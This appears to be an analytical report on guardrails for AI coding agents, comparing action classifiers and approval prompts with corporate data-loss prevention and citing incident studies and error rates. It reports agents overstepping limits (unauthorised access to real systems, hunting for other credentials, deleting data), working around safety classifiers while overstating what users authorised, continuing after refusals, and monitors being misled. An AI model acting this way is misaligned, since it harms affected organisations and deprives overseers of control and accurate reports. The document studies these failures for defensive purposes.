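In those tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. Their instructions wrongly said they had no internet access. Anthropic at first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. But the models never pursued any goal except the exercise, so this looks like a severe form of what Anthropic elsewhere calls overeagerness.

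A guardrail has to block the action whatever we call the cause, but biased reasoning can defeat some guardrails. Anthropic found that a monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident the company considered most worrying, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the systems as simulated. An email scanner that checks for Social Security numbers can't be misled this way by an employee's reasoning.

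The UK AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour when it tested Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In both sets of tests, the models had been asked to break into something and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its own four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use. The rates from these tests shouldn't be applied to an agent doing routine work such as fixing a login bug.

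### What makes agents harder to guard

Coding agents can do damage before a person has time to respond. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the 48,000 files allegedly disappeared in 103 seconds. The FDIC took between 4 and 68 days to find its departing employees' downloads, but even a reviewer who read every alert within the hour would be too late to save a database that an agent deletes in nine seconds. Guardrails therefore have to allow or block an action before it runs, whereas many companies set DLP only to log or warn.

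Agents also act more often, so they set off more false alarms. Suppose a clerk sends 40 emails outside the company a day and a developer's agents make 2,000 tool calls. A rule that blocks 0.5% of harmless events would interrupt the clerk about once a week and the agents ten times a day. To interrupt the agents as rarely as the clerk, the rule would need a false positive rate 50 times lower.

Coding agents can also destroy things, which makes them harder to guard with methods borrowed from DLP. An email scanner can check whether a message contains a customer's bank details, but the word "delete" in a command doesn't show whether the company still needs the file. However, a company will probably notice a missing database when its product stops working, while it may never find out about a leaked customer list. So the destructive actions that a guardrail misses should be easier to count than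 the leaks it misses.

Agents may also look for another way to finish a task when something stops them. In Anthropic's examples, an agent whose upload to an internal drive failed tried to publish the report publicly, and another that hit a login error looked for other credentials. Ordinary errors stopped both agents, but a guardrail's refusal can have the same effect. During internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model, trying to finish the user's task, worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

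This and related behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the model responses that Anthropic monitored. At a company whose agents produce a million responses a day, a rate just under that would mean nearly 100 cases a day. The true rate could be higher, since Anthropic could count only what its monitoring caught. Employees also work around controls, but an agent can try several workarounds in a minute.

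Repeated attempts make a guardrail's misses add up. If it misses a fraction $m$ of harmful attempts, and an agent makes up to $n$ different attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-m)^n$$

With $m$ at 10%, that is 27% after three attempts and 41% after five. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and are probably too high if the attempts resemble each other, but they show why it helps to stop an agent after a few refusals, as auto mode does.

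Attackers can hijack an agent much as they can fool a clerk with a fraudulent email, but they have more opportunities to do it. An agent may read dozens of files and web pages for a single task, and any of them could contain an attacker's instructions. A hijacked agent is more like a thief than a careless employee, because the attacker has a reason to disguise the data. DLP did badly when the tax agency's auditors posed as that kind of insider.

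A warning is also less likely to change an agent's behaviour than an employee's. The hospital staff who received an email about snooping knew they might face discipline. An agent can respond to a refusal within a session, but it will usually start the next session with no record of that refusal unless somebody has saved the lesson in its instructions.

### What makes agents easier to guard

Coding agents leave much better records than employees do. Each tool call is a structured request that names the tool and the exact command. A company can therefore keep a searchable log of what an agent did, which gives a reviewer much more information than the FDIC's reviewer had.

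Good records let a company review its agents' work in a way it could never review its employees' work. When Anthropic investigated its cybersecurity incidents, it searched about 481 million transcripts of agents' work for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (2%) that were flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. But an earlier, narrower search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including the fourth incident, so a search can miss incidents even when the records are complete.

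A guardrail can also compare an action with what the user asked for. If a user asks for read-only billing access and the agent chooses a role with full administrative control, the transcript shows the mismatch. DLP software that inspects a payroll clerk's email usually has no record that an accountant asked for it.

Anthropic tested how much the user's messages matter by giving its classifier the agent's tool calls without them. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. So seeing the user's request seems to help the classifier avoid false alarms, which have been DLP's most persistent problem.

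Wang and colleagues are more sceptical about this. They argue that a request such as "fix this bug" is too vague to settle what the agent may do, and that no model, however capable, can supply information the user never gave. They also point out that, by their count, none of 21 agent products used this kind of check in April 2026. That second argument is much weaker now, since Anthropic announced in August that auto mode would be the default on most of its Claude Code plans. The first is stronger. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't specify whether the user means those on the laptop or the shared server, so both the agent and the guardrail lack that information. The advantage over DLP is real but smaller for vague requests, which are probably common.

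Guardrails for agents can also spread faster because a few vendors control the software in which agents run. Anthropic announced the change of default on 7 August 2026 and began applying it to new sessions a week later. The tax agency's first DLP component, by contrast, went live more than two years late. However, Anthropic initially left auto mode optional for large enterprise customers, so companies with the most elaborate controls may move more slowly.

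This advantage has limits too. A default in Claude Code has no effect in another company's editor, even if that editor's agent runs a Claude model, as Cursor's did when it deleted the PocketOS database. And a vendor's mistake in a shared guardrail leaves all its customers with the same gap.

The cost of a wrong block may be the most important difference in guardrails' favour. Anthropic says that a false alarm in auto mode costs a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way to do the task. If a person loses an hour and an agent loses a minute, a company can afford a much stricter rule for the agent. Let $p$ be the chance that a flagged action is harmful, $L$ the loss if it goes ahead, and $c$ the cost of blocking it wrongly. Blocking is worthwhile when

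$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a harmful action loses 100 hours of work and a wrong block wastes an hour, blocking saves time overall when at least about 1% of blocked actions are harmful. If a wrong block wastes a minute, about one in 6,000 is enough. The shorter delay more than offsets the fiftyfold increase in false alarms in the earlier example, since 50 lost minutes are less than one lost hour.

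However, how easily an agent can retry after a false alarm depends on the guardrail. An action classifier can refuse one command and let the agent continue, but with inference hooks, a false alarm can hold up the developer's whole session. Companies that reuse their DLP rules may therefore have to handle an agent's volume of events without the benefit of easy retries.

### What happens when the model changes

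Companies replace their staff gradually, so last year's DLP results are a reasonable guide to this year's. But when a company upgrades the model behind its coding agents, they can all start behaving differently on the same day.

An agent's behavior can change a lot between model versions. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a test sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5, which came out five months earlier. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of its cybersecurity incidents in one simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

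Models from different companies also differ in how easily prompt injection can hijack them. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Without extra safeguards, 19% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with an average of 0.09% for Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic paid for the test, which left out the protections in each company's own browser tools, but the gap is too large to ignore. Letting developers switch models may change a company's risk of hijacking more than any of its guardrails do.

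A new model isn't necessarily safer in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test, but refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

Test results may also overstate the improvement, because newer models recognise tests more often. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audits, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for saying little about how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. Those audits are separate from the sandbox tests, so the 3.1% may be accurate, but a company shouldn't assume that its own agents will behave as well.

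A safer model can make a guardrail look worse. Suppose half of a guardrail's alerts are correct, and a new model attempts harmful actions about one-thirteenth as often, roughly the fall from 39% to 3.1%. If nothing else changes, only about 7% of alerts will be correct. An administrator might conclude that the guardrail had broken and loosen it, though it would still be catching the same share of harmful actions. A new model can also make a guardrail look better than it is. If the model makes different mistakes that the guardrail was never tuned to catch, the guardrail will raise fewer alerts because it is missing more of them.

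Vendors sometimes change their safeguards when they release a new version of a model. In early tests, Anthropic's classifiers for risky cybersecurity and biology requests blocked about 55% fewer requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. A customer couldn't confirm that from the drop in blocks alone. Checking it would require running the same harmful and harmless requests through both versions.

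## Do people catch dangerous actions when an agent asks for approval?

Because a coding agent can delete a database in seconds, many products ask the developer for approval before the agent acts. Wang and colleagues found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026. But a prompt only helps if the developer refuses harmful actions. In an experiment with more than a thousand people, about six in seven approved a clearly dangerous command.

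### What the developer sees

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent needs approval for most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the agent tries to run a project's tests, and the approval prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the command, `npm test`. The developer can approve the command once, approve it and not be asked again about commands that begin the same way, approve it and switch to auto mode, or reject it. The second option saves an allow rule that also applies to later sessions in the same repository.

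OpenAI's Codex asks less often because it runs in a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can read files, edit files and run commands within the project folder by default, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. According to GitHub, users of the command-line version of Copilot can approve a command once or approve the tool for the rest of the session. They can also approve a website for the current session and all later ones.

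Developers who want manual approval increasingly have to choose it. By late November, Anthropic had made auto mode, which uses an action classifier, the usual starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026 to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what the evaluation was for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the ordinary one in a single approval prompt. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the action classifier's decisions on the same commands.

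| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate is bad regardless, but the classifier's means little without knowing how often it also blocked safe commands.

The testers would also have added little as a second check. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

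Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, the tendency to respond less to something that keeps recurring. But habituation during the session explains few of the misses. If testers had blocked 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved 874. Most testers apparently weren't reading closely at the start either, perhaps because they had learned to click through prompts before the study. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point, so testers who saw it late may have differed in other ways from those who saw it early.

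The test environment could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read carefully than a developer with access to a production database, but people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. Anthropic also benefits from a low number, since it was replacing manual approval with its own classifier. The catch rate for developers on their own projects could therefore be quite different from 13.6%, but even if it were three times as high, they would still approve most dangerous commands.

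The testers also weren't working on their own project, so they lacked the main advantage a person has over a classifier, which is knowing things that nobody told the agent, such as which of two databases customers depend on. The experiment is therefore good evidence about commands that anyone should recognise as dangerous, but it provides little evidence about commands that only the project's owner would recognise.

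Anthropic's data from real sessions provide weaker evidence in the same direction. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own modes. If developers prefer manual approval for riskier work, that would make manual approval look worse than it is.

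### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%, from March 2026.

People may well catch dangerous actions, but we can't tell from the approval rate, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Suppose two developers each see 1,000 prompts, five of them for dangerous commands. The first reads every prompt and refuses the five dangerous commands, plus 25 that take the wrong approach to the task. The second refuses 30 prompts at random. Both approve 97%, but the second has an 86% chance of approving all five dangerous commands.

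*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's action classifier approved an even larger share, about 99% of the requests that would otherwise have gone to a person at OpenAI. A classifier can't get bored, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that a reviewer has stopped paying attention. The rise from 93% to 97% at Anthropic is also ambiguous, because users may have become less careful or newer models may propose fewer commands worth refusing.

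The experiment is much more informative because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they did so about 3% of the time, as ordinary users do, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. After 50 prompts, they refused the dangerous command 5% of the time, so on that assumption they could barely tell it from a harmless one.

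### Allow rules and sessions without prompts

The 97% also covers only the prompts that people still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts. 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

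An allow rule for `npm test` only lets the agent run a project's tests. But Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% have a rule for a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data over the network. It's unclear whether these percentages are of all users or only those with rules. If they are of all users, almost everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had the same kind of rule for Python.

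Some use of bypass mode is reasonable. Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments such as containers, where the agent can't do much damage, and some bypass sessions presumably run there. But Trębacz and colleagues say frustration with approval prompts also drives people to turn them off. Gusto, a customer that Anthropic quotes, says it adopted auto mode because its engineers were moving toward turning prompts off too.

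Like an allow rule, a DLP exception for a team or destination removes an interruption today but usually stays in place after the reason for it has gone. Wang and colleagues point out that agents' permissions tend only to widen, because the products have no systematic way to revoke those a developer no longer needs. Auto mode partly fixes this by ignoring the broadest allow rules while it is on.

### What developers say they do

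Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something "every 10 seconds" cancelled out the time the agent was supposed to save.

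In the survey, 76.6% of respondents also said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to handle more prompts than anyone can read, but it requires people to notice that a request is unusual, and most of Anthropic's testers didn't.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed developers who use coding agents and kept 203 of 583 responses after removing careless, duplicate and suspicious ones. They asked about seven types of action, and 64% of respondents often approved at least one type without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other connected services.

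Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't much more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be chance. So a company can't assume that developers who review code carefully are also catching dangerous commands. A command that copies customer data to the wrong place may leave no trace in the code they review.

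Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve more actions probably see more of them go wrong, which may explain the gap. Still, the finding suggests that awareness training may not make developers review actions more closely.

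Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own habits, and people may overestimate how careful they are. Nearly half the respondents in one survey said they read requests carefully, while fewer than one in seven testers caught a dangerous one. The groups differ, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Approving a familiar, low-risk command without reading it closely can also be reasonable.

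### The same pattern as DLP warnings

Researchers knew about habituation to warnings long before coding agents existed. A 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that people habituate less to a warning whose appearance changes. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command appeared in the same box as the harmless ones.

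Code reviewers also show signs of habituation. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub over about seven months of 2025. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, and reviewers wrote fewer comments on the code. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation but can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would justify approving more of it.

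In Rahman and colleagues' study of a secret scanner, developers removed the flagged text or abandoned the change after about half of the warnings. Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of approval prompts. These figures measure different things, but much of the gap probably comes from when each control interrupts. The scanner interrupts only when it finds something suspicious, while Claude Code's manual mode interrupts before most commands, suspicious or not.

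If we treat approval prompts as DLP alerts, their precision is very low. If one prompt in 1,000 precedes a harmful action, precision is 0.1%, and a developer who answers 100 prompts a day will see one real danger every two working weeks on average. The snooping hospital staff, by contrast, received a single email about something they had actually done.

### What people can still catch

People do better when they have few decisions to make and can understand them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 60% of those overreaching actions and allowed 94%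 of the actions the task required.

That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, and the participants were less technical. But there were only 18 prompts, each described the action in plain language, and participants had no other work to do. Seven of the actions were out of bounds, which also gave participants good reason to stay alert. Some of those seven were harmless enough that a user might welcome them, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved. Only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

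Letting people set rules in advance didn't improve on this. Another group in Yan's study could set each of four kinds of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, leaving most decisions for later. They then approved most of the overreaching actions they were asked about, and the group blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions overall. The comparison isn't perfect, because Yan added some participants to this group later instead of assigning them at random.

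More time helps, but reviewers still miss many defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers check code from an agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks didn't reveal. The programmers corrected the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on those tasks and 5.8 minutes on the ones where they missed it. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking them whether they were sure wouldn't have helped much.

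People were more careful after a visible failure, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but if attention fades that fast, it would help explain why a developer stops reading after 50 harmless prompts.

Users seem to pay much more attention to plans than to single commands. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, 13 times as often as they refuse a permission request. A plan usually comes before the work begins, when the developer is still thinking about the task. It describes the whole approach in ordinary language, so comparing it with what they wanted is easier than working out what a shell command will do. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers stepped in more often because an agent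 had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%).

The 39% doesn't mean people catch 39% of dangerous plans. The option for rejecting a plan in Claude Code is "No, keep planning", so many rejections are probably requests for a revision. People who ask for a plan may also be more careful than average. And a plan leaves out details that can matter. A developer might refuse a plan to restructure the production database but approve one to "reset the test database", and the agent could then connect to the wrong database.

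So it makes sense to have people review plans and a few consequential actions, and let sandboxes and classifiers handle the rest. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative case from inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed approval, but a classifier left three for the user. Participants in Yan's study took about eight seconds per prompt. At that pace, 720 prompts would take 96 minutes, so a developer could spend ten minutes on each of the three and still save more than an hour.

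Fewer prompts won't be enough, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The prompt also needs to make the danger easy to see. Salerno and colleagues suggest showing whether an action can be undone, and Wu and colleagues suggest previewing what it will change. Neither group tested its suggestion, but developers who inspected line-by-line changes in code were less likely to approve destructive commands, perhaps because they were used to checking something concrete. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is reasonable if the reviewer knows the system and has time to look.

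Even after a developer correctly refuses an action, the agent may try to do the same thing another way. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. Claude Code lets developers explain a refusal, so they can object to the whole approach, but the agent still has to interpret the explanation correctly.

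## How accurate are automated checks on an agent's actions?

People approve most dangerous commands, so Anthropic and OpenAI now use a model to make many of the approval decisions. The published error rates on ordinary work look fairly good. Anthropic's action classifier wrongly blocks about one harmless action in 250 and seems to stop most dangerous ones. It does much worse when the danger depends on information it doesn't have, such as who owns the job an agent is about to cancel.

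### How auto mode decides

Suppose a developer using Claude Code in auto mode asks it to fix a failing test and "clean up the old branches". The agent can read and search files without any check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because developers can review those edits later through version control. The command that runs the tests skips the classifier if the developer has a narrow allow rule for it. Anthropic lets companies suspend such rules so that the classifier checks nearly every shell command, which adds some delay.

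Then the agent tries to delete 12 branches from the shared server. Claude Code first applies any deny or ask rules. If none matches, the command goes to the classifier, as do web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer, with instructions to err toward blocking. Most actions pass this stage, which keeps the check fast. If the answer is to block, the model gets the same material again with instructions to reason carefully. The action is stopped only if the model decides to block it again, so the second stage can undo a mistaken block but can't catch anything the first stage missed.

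The classifier receives the developer's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Without the results, however, the classifier may have no information about who created the 12 branches. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions.

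Some of the classifier's rules are absolute, such as the one against sending secrets outside the company. Others don't apply if the developer specifically asked for the action. If a developer says "Clean up the old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server, the classifier should block the deletion because the request didn't mention that server.

The agent then receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to find a safer way, such as deleting only the branches on the laptop. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer, or stops if no developer is present. If the classifier gives no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, whereas inference hooks let the request through by default.

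### What 52 dangerous actions can show

In March 2026 Anthropic published the classifier's error rates on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is the most important of these figures and the least certain. It corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases. A standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

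$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 9/52$, $n = 52$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval for the share of overeager actions the classifier misses runs from about 9% to 30%. Narrowing it to plus or minus three percentage points would take about 600 cases. These are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice.

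The set is also biased because it includes only dangerous actions that somebody noticed. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are probably subtler, so the classifier may miss a larger share of them.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. This supports Wang and colleagues' argument that a vague request doesn't contain enough information to settle what an agent may do.

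The 5.7% figure for leaks is more precise, with an interval of about 4% to 7%. Many of these leaks involved disguised data, and the tax agency's DLP did badly on that kind of test. But Anthropic generated the cases, and a real attacker might disguise data differently.

The 0.4% false positive rate comes from real work by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 tool calls included file reads and other actions that skip the classifier. If they did, the rate among the actions the classifier checks would be higher.

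### One million actions

Suppose the classifier checks a million actions by a company's agents, and 100 (an invented number) of those actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's error rates, the results would be as follows.

| | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 93 | 85,000 | 0.1% |
| Both stages | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |

A precision of 2% is about as bad as that of the hypothetical DLP rule that flagged 16 leaks and 1,000 harmless emails a day. But it is much easier to tolerate, because nobody has to read the 4,000 false alarms. The classifier has already blocked the dangerous actions, and after a block the agent usually tries something else. If each wrong block delays an agent by a minute, agents lose about 67 hours in total over a million actions. In log-only DLP, by contrast, any leak that the reviewer doesn't reach has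 already gone out.

Precision still matters to anyone who reads the refusals. A security team checking whether an attacker had hijacked one of its agents would have to look for 83 real cases among 4,083 refusals.

Across the interval of 9% to 30% around the 17% miss rate, precision stays near 2%, but the number of dangerous actions that run varies from nine to 30.

The second stage lets about ten more dangerous actions through but makes about 81,000 fewer wrong blocks. Without it, each extra dangerous action caught would come with roughly 8,100 wrong blocks, or 135 hours at a minute each. That might be reasonable for commands that could destroy a production database, but probably not for most work. At a wrong-block rate of 8.5%, a session would also reach its limit of 20 refusals from wrong blocks alone after about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%.

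### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, got far worse results from auto mode in April. They gave an agent 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. In each test environment, the user was entitled to change some targets but not others that looked almost the same. For instance, one job might belong to the ticket the user had mentioned and a similar job to a different ticket. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something.

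| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Safe actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| Skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from edits to files in the project folder, which skipped the classifier because auto mode allows them by design. In the test, those files controlled the jobs and stored data, so an edit could delete something important. In most software projects, an edit to source code deletes nothing outside the project, and version control can restore the old version. So the 51 misses are most relevant to companies that keep the settings for live systems in their project folders.

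Without those edits, the classifier still missed 70.3%, well above the top of Anthropic's interval, probably mainly because the right and wrong targets were so similar. An agent that lists the jobs can see which ones belong to the user, but the classifier doesn't receive that list. Ji and colleagues suggest that it judged commands by how risky they looked, not by whether the user had authorised that particular target.

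Vague wording seems to have only a modest effect on the miss rate, which was 80.8% for the most explicit requests and 87.8% for the vaguest, with no steady trend in between. The classifier was more cautious when the targets were in production, but not much more accurate. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, while the share of safe actions it blocked rose from 9% to 35%.

The classifier did much worse here than in the million-action example, but its precision was higher, at 55% (27 of 49 blocks) compared with 2%, because more than half of the actions here were unsafe.

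The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 with no permission checks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers tested one model with simulated tools and had another model judge each action, though a person agreed with the second model on 44 of 50 actions. They describe the workload as deliberately hard and don't claim that their results contradict Anthropic's figure.

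A company's miss rate depends on how often its agents face choices like these. If a quarter of dangerous actions resembled the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52 cases, the classifier would miss about 33% overall.

### What changed by August

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

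Apollo also tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version had missed 12% of these attacks too, the new version's miss rate would be about 8%, so the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks Anthropic had studied.

These attacks were designed to fool the classifier, so the 7% can't replace the 17% for overeager actions. Anthropic also didn't publish a new false positive rate. Some of the improvement may have come from blocking more actions of every kind, as happened with production targets in the stress test.

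Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is closer to what a company wants to know because it measures harm in real use. Serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every level of severity, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode.

Another problem with the comparison is that both figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose developers ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and Anthropic's safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would contain serious harm, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so the result, though mildly encouraging, doesn't establish that auto mode halves the harm.

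### What customers report

Gusto, a payroll software company, found that about 10% of its Claude Code sessions since mid-May included a refusal. Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks".

The figure is only a block rate, so it doesn't show that. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 of them has a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. So if Gusto's sessions average a few dozen checked actions, wrong blocks alone could account for all the refusals. Gusto would have to review a sample of the refusals to find out.

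Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three companies, including Gusto, for Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. One Gusto engineer said that the refusals made sense and that the agent had been drifting from the original request. This is more encouraging than the 10% figure, although Anthropic presumably chose satisfied customers.

The same engineer turns auto mode off when working on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer who uses auto mode for all coding still reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Nuro's engineers also use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands. A manager at Garner Health configured the classifier not to approve messages to other people. These customers trust the classifier with routine work but rely on human review or fixed rules for the actions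 they consider riskiest.

Companies can also reduce false alarms by describing their systems to the classifier. By default, it treats only the project folder and the servers already linked to that folder as trusted, so it may block a push to another company repository. According to Anthropic, listing the company's code-hosting accounts and main internal services fixes the most common false alarms. Administrators write these entries in ordinary English, which is much easier than tuning DLP patterns.

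Developers can add their own exceptions, which override some of the company's rules, and an administrator who writes a custom list can accidentally discard the built-in one. As with DLP rules, these lists will probably become looser over time as people complain about wrong blocks.

### OpenAI's reviewer

In Codex, a second agent can answer the approval requests that would otherwise go to the developer, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. This reviewer doesn't check actions that the sandbox already allows, so it can't stop the coding agent from deleting a developer's work in the project folder.

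Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can read files itself. It could therefore check who owns a branch before allowing a deletion, but it could also be exposed to an attacker's instructions or a persuasive explanation from the agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers at OpenAI found ways to mislead it and that the company was working to fix them.

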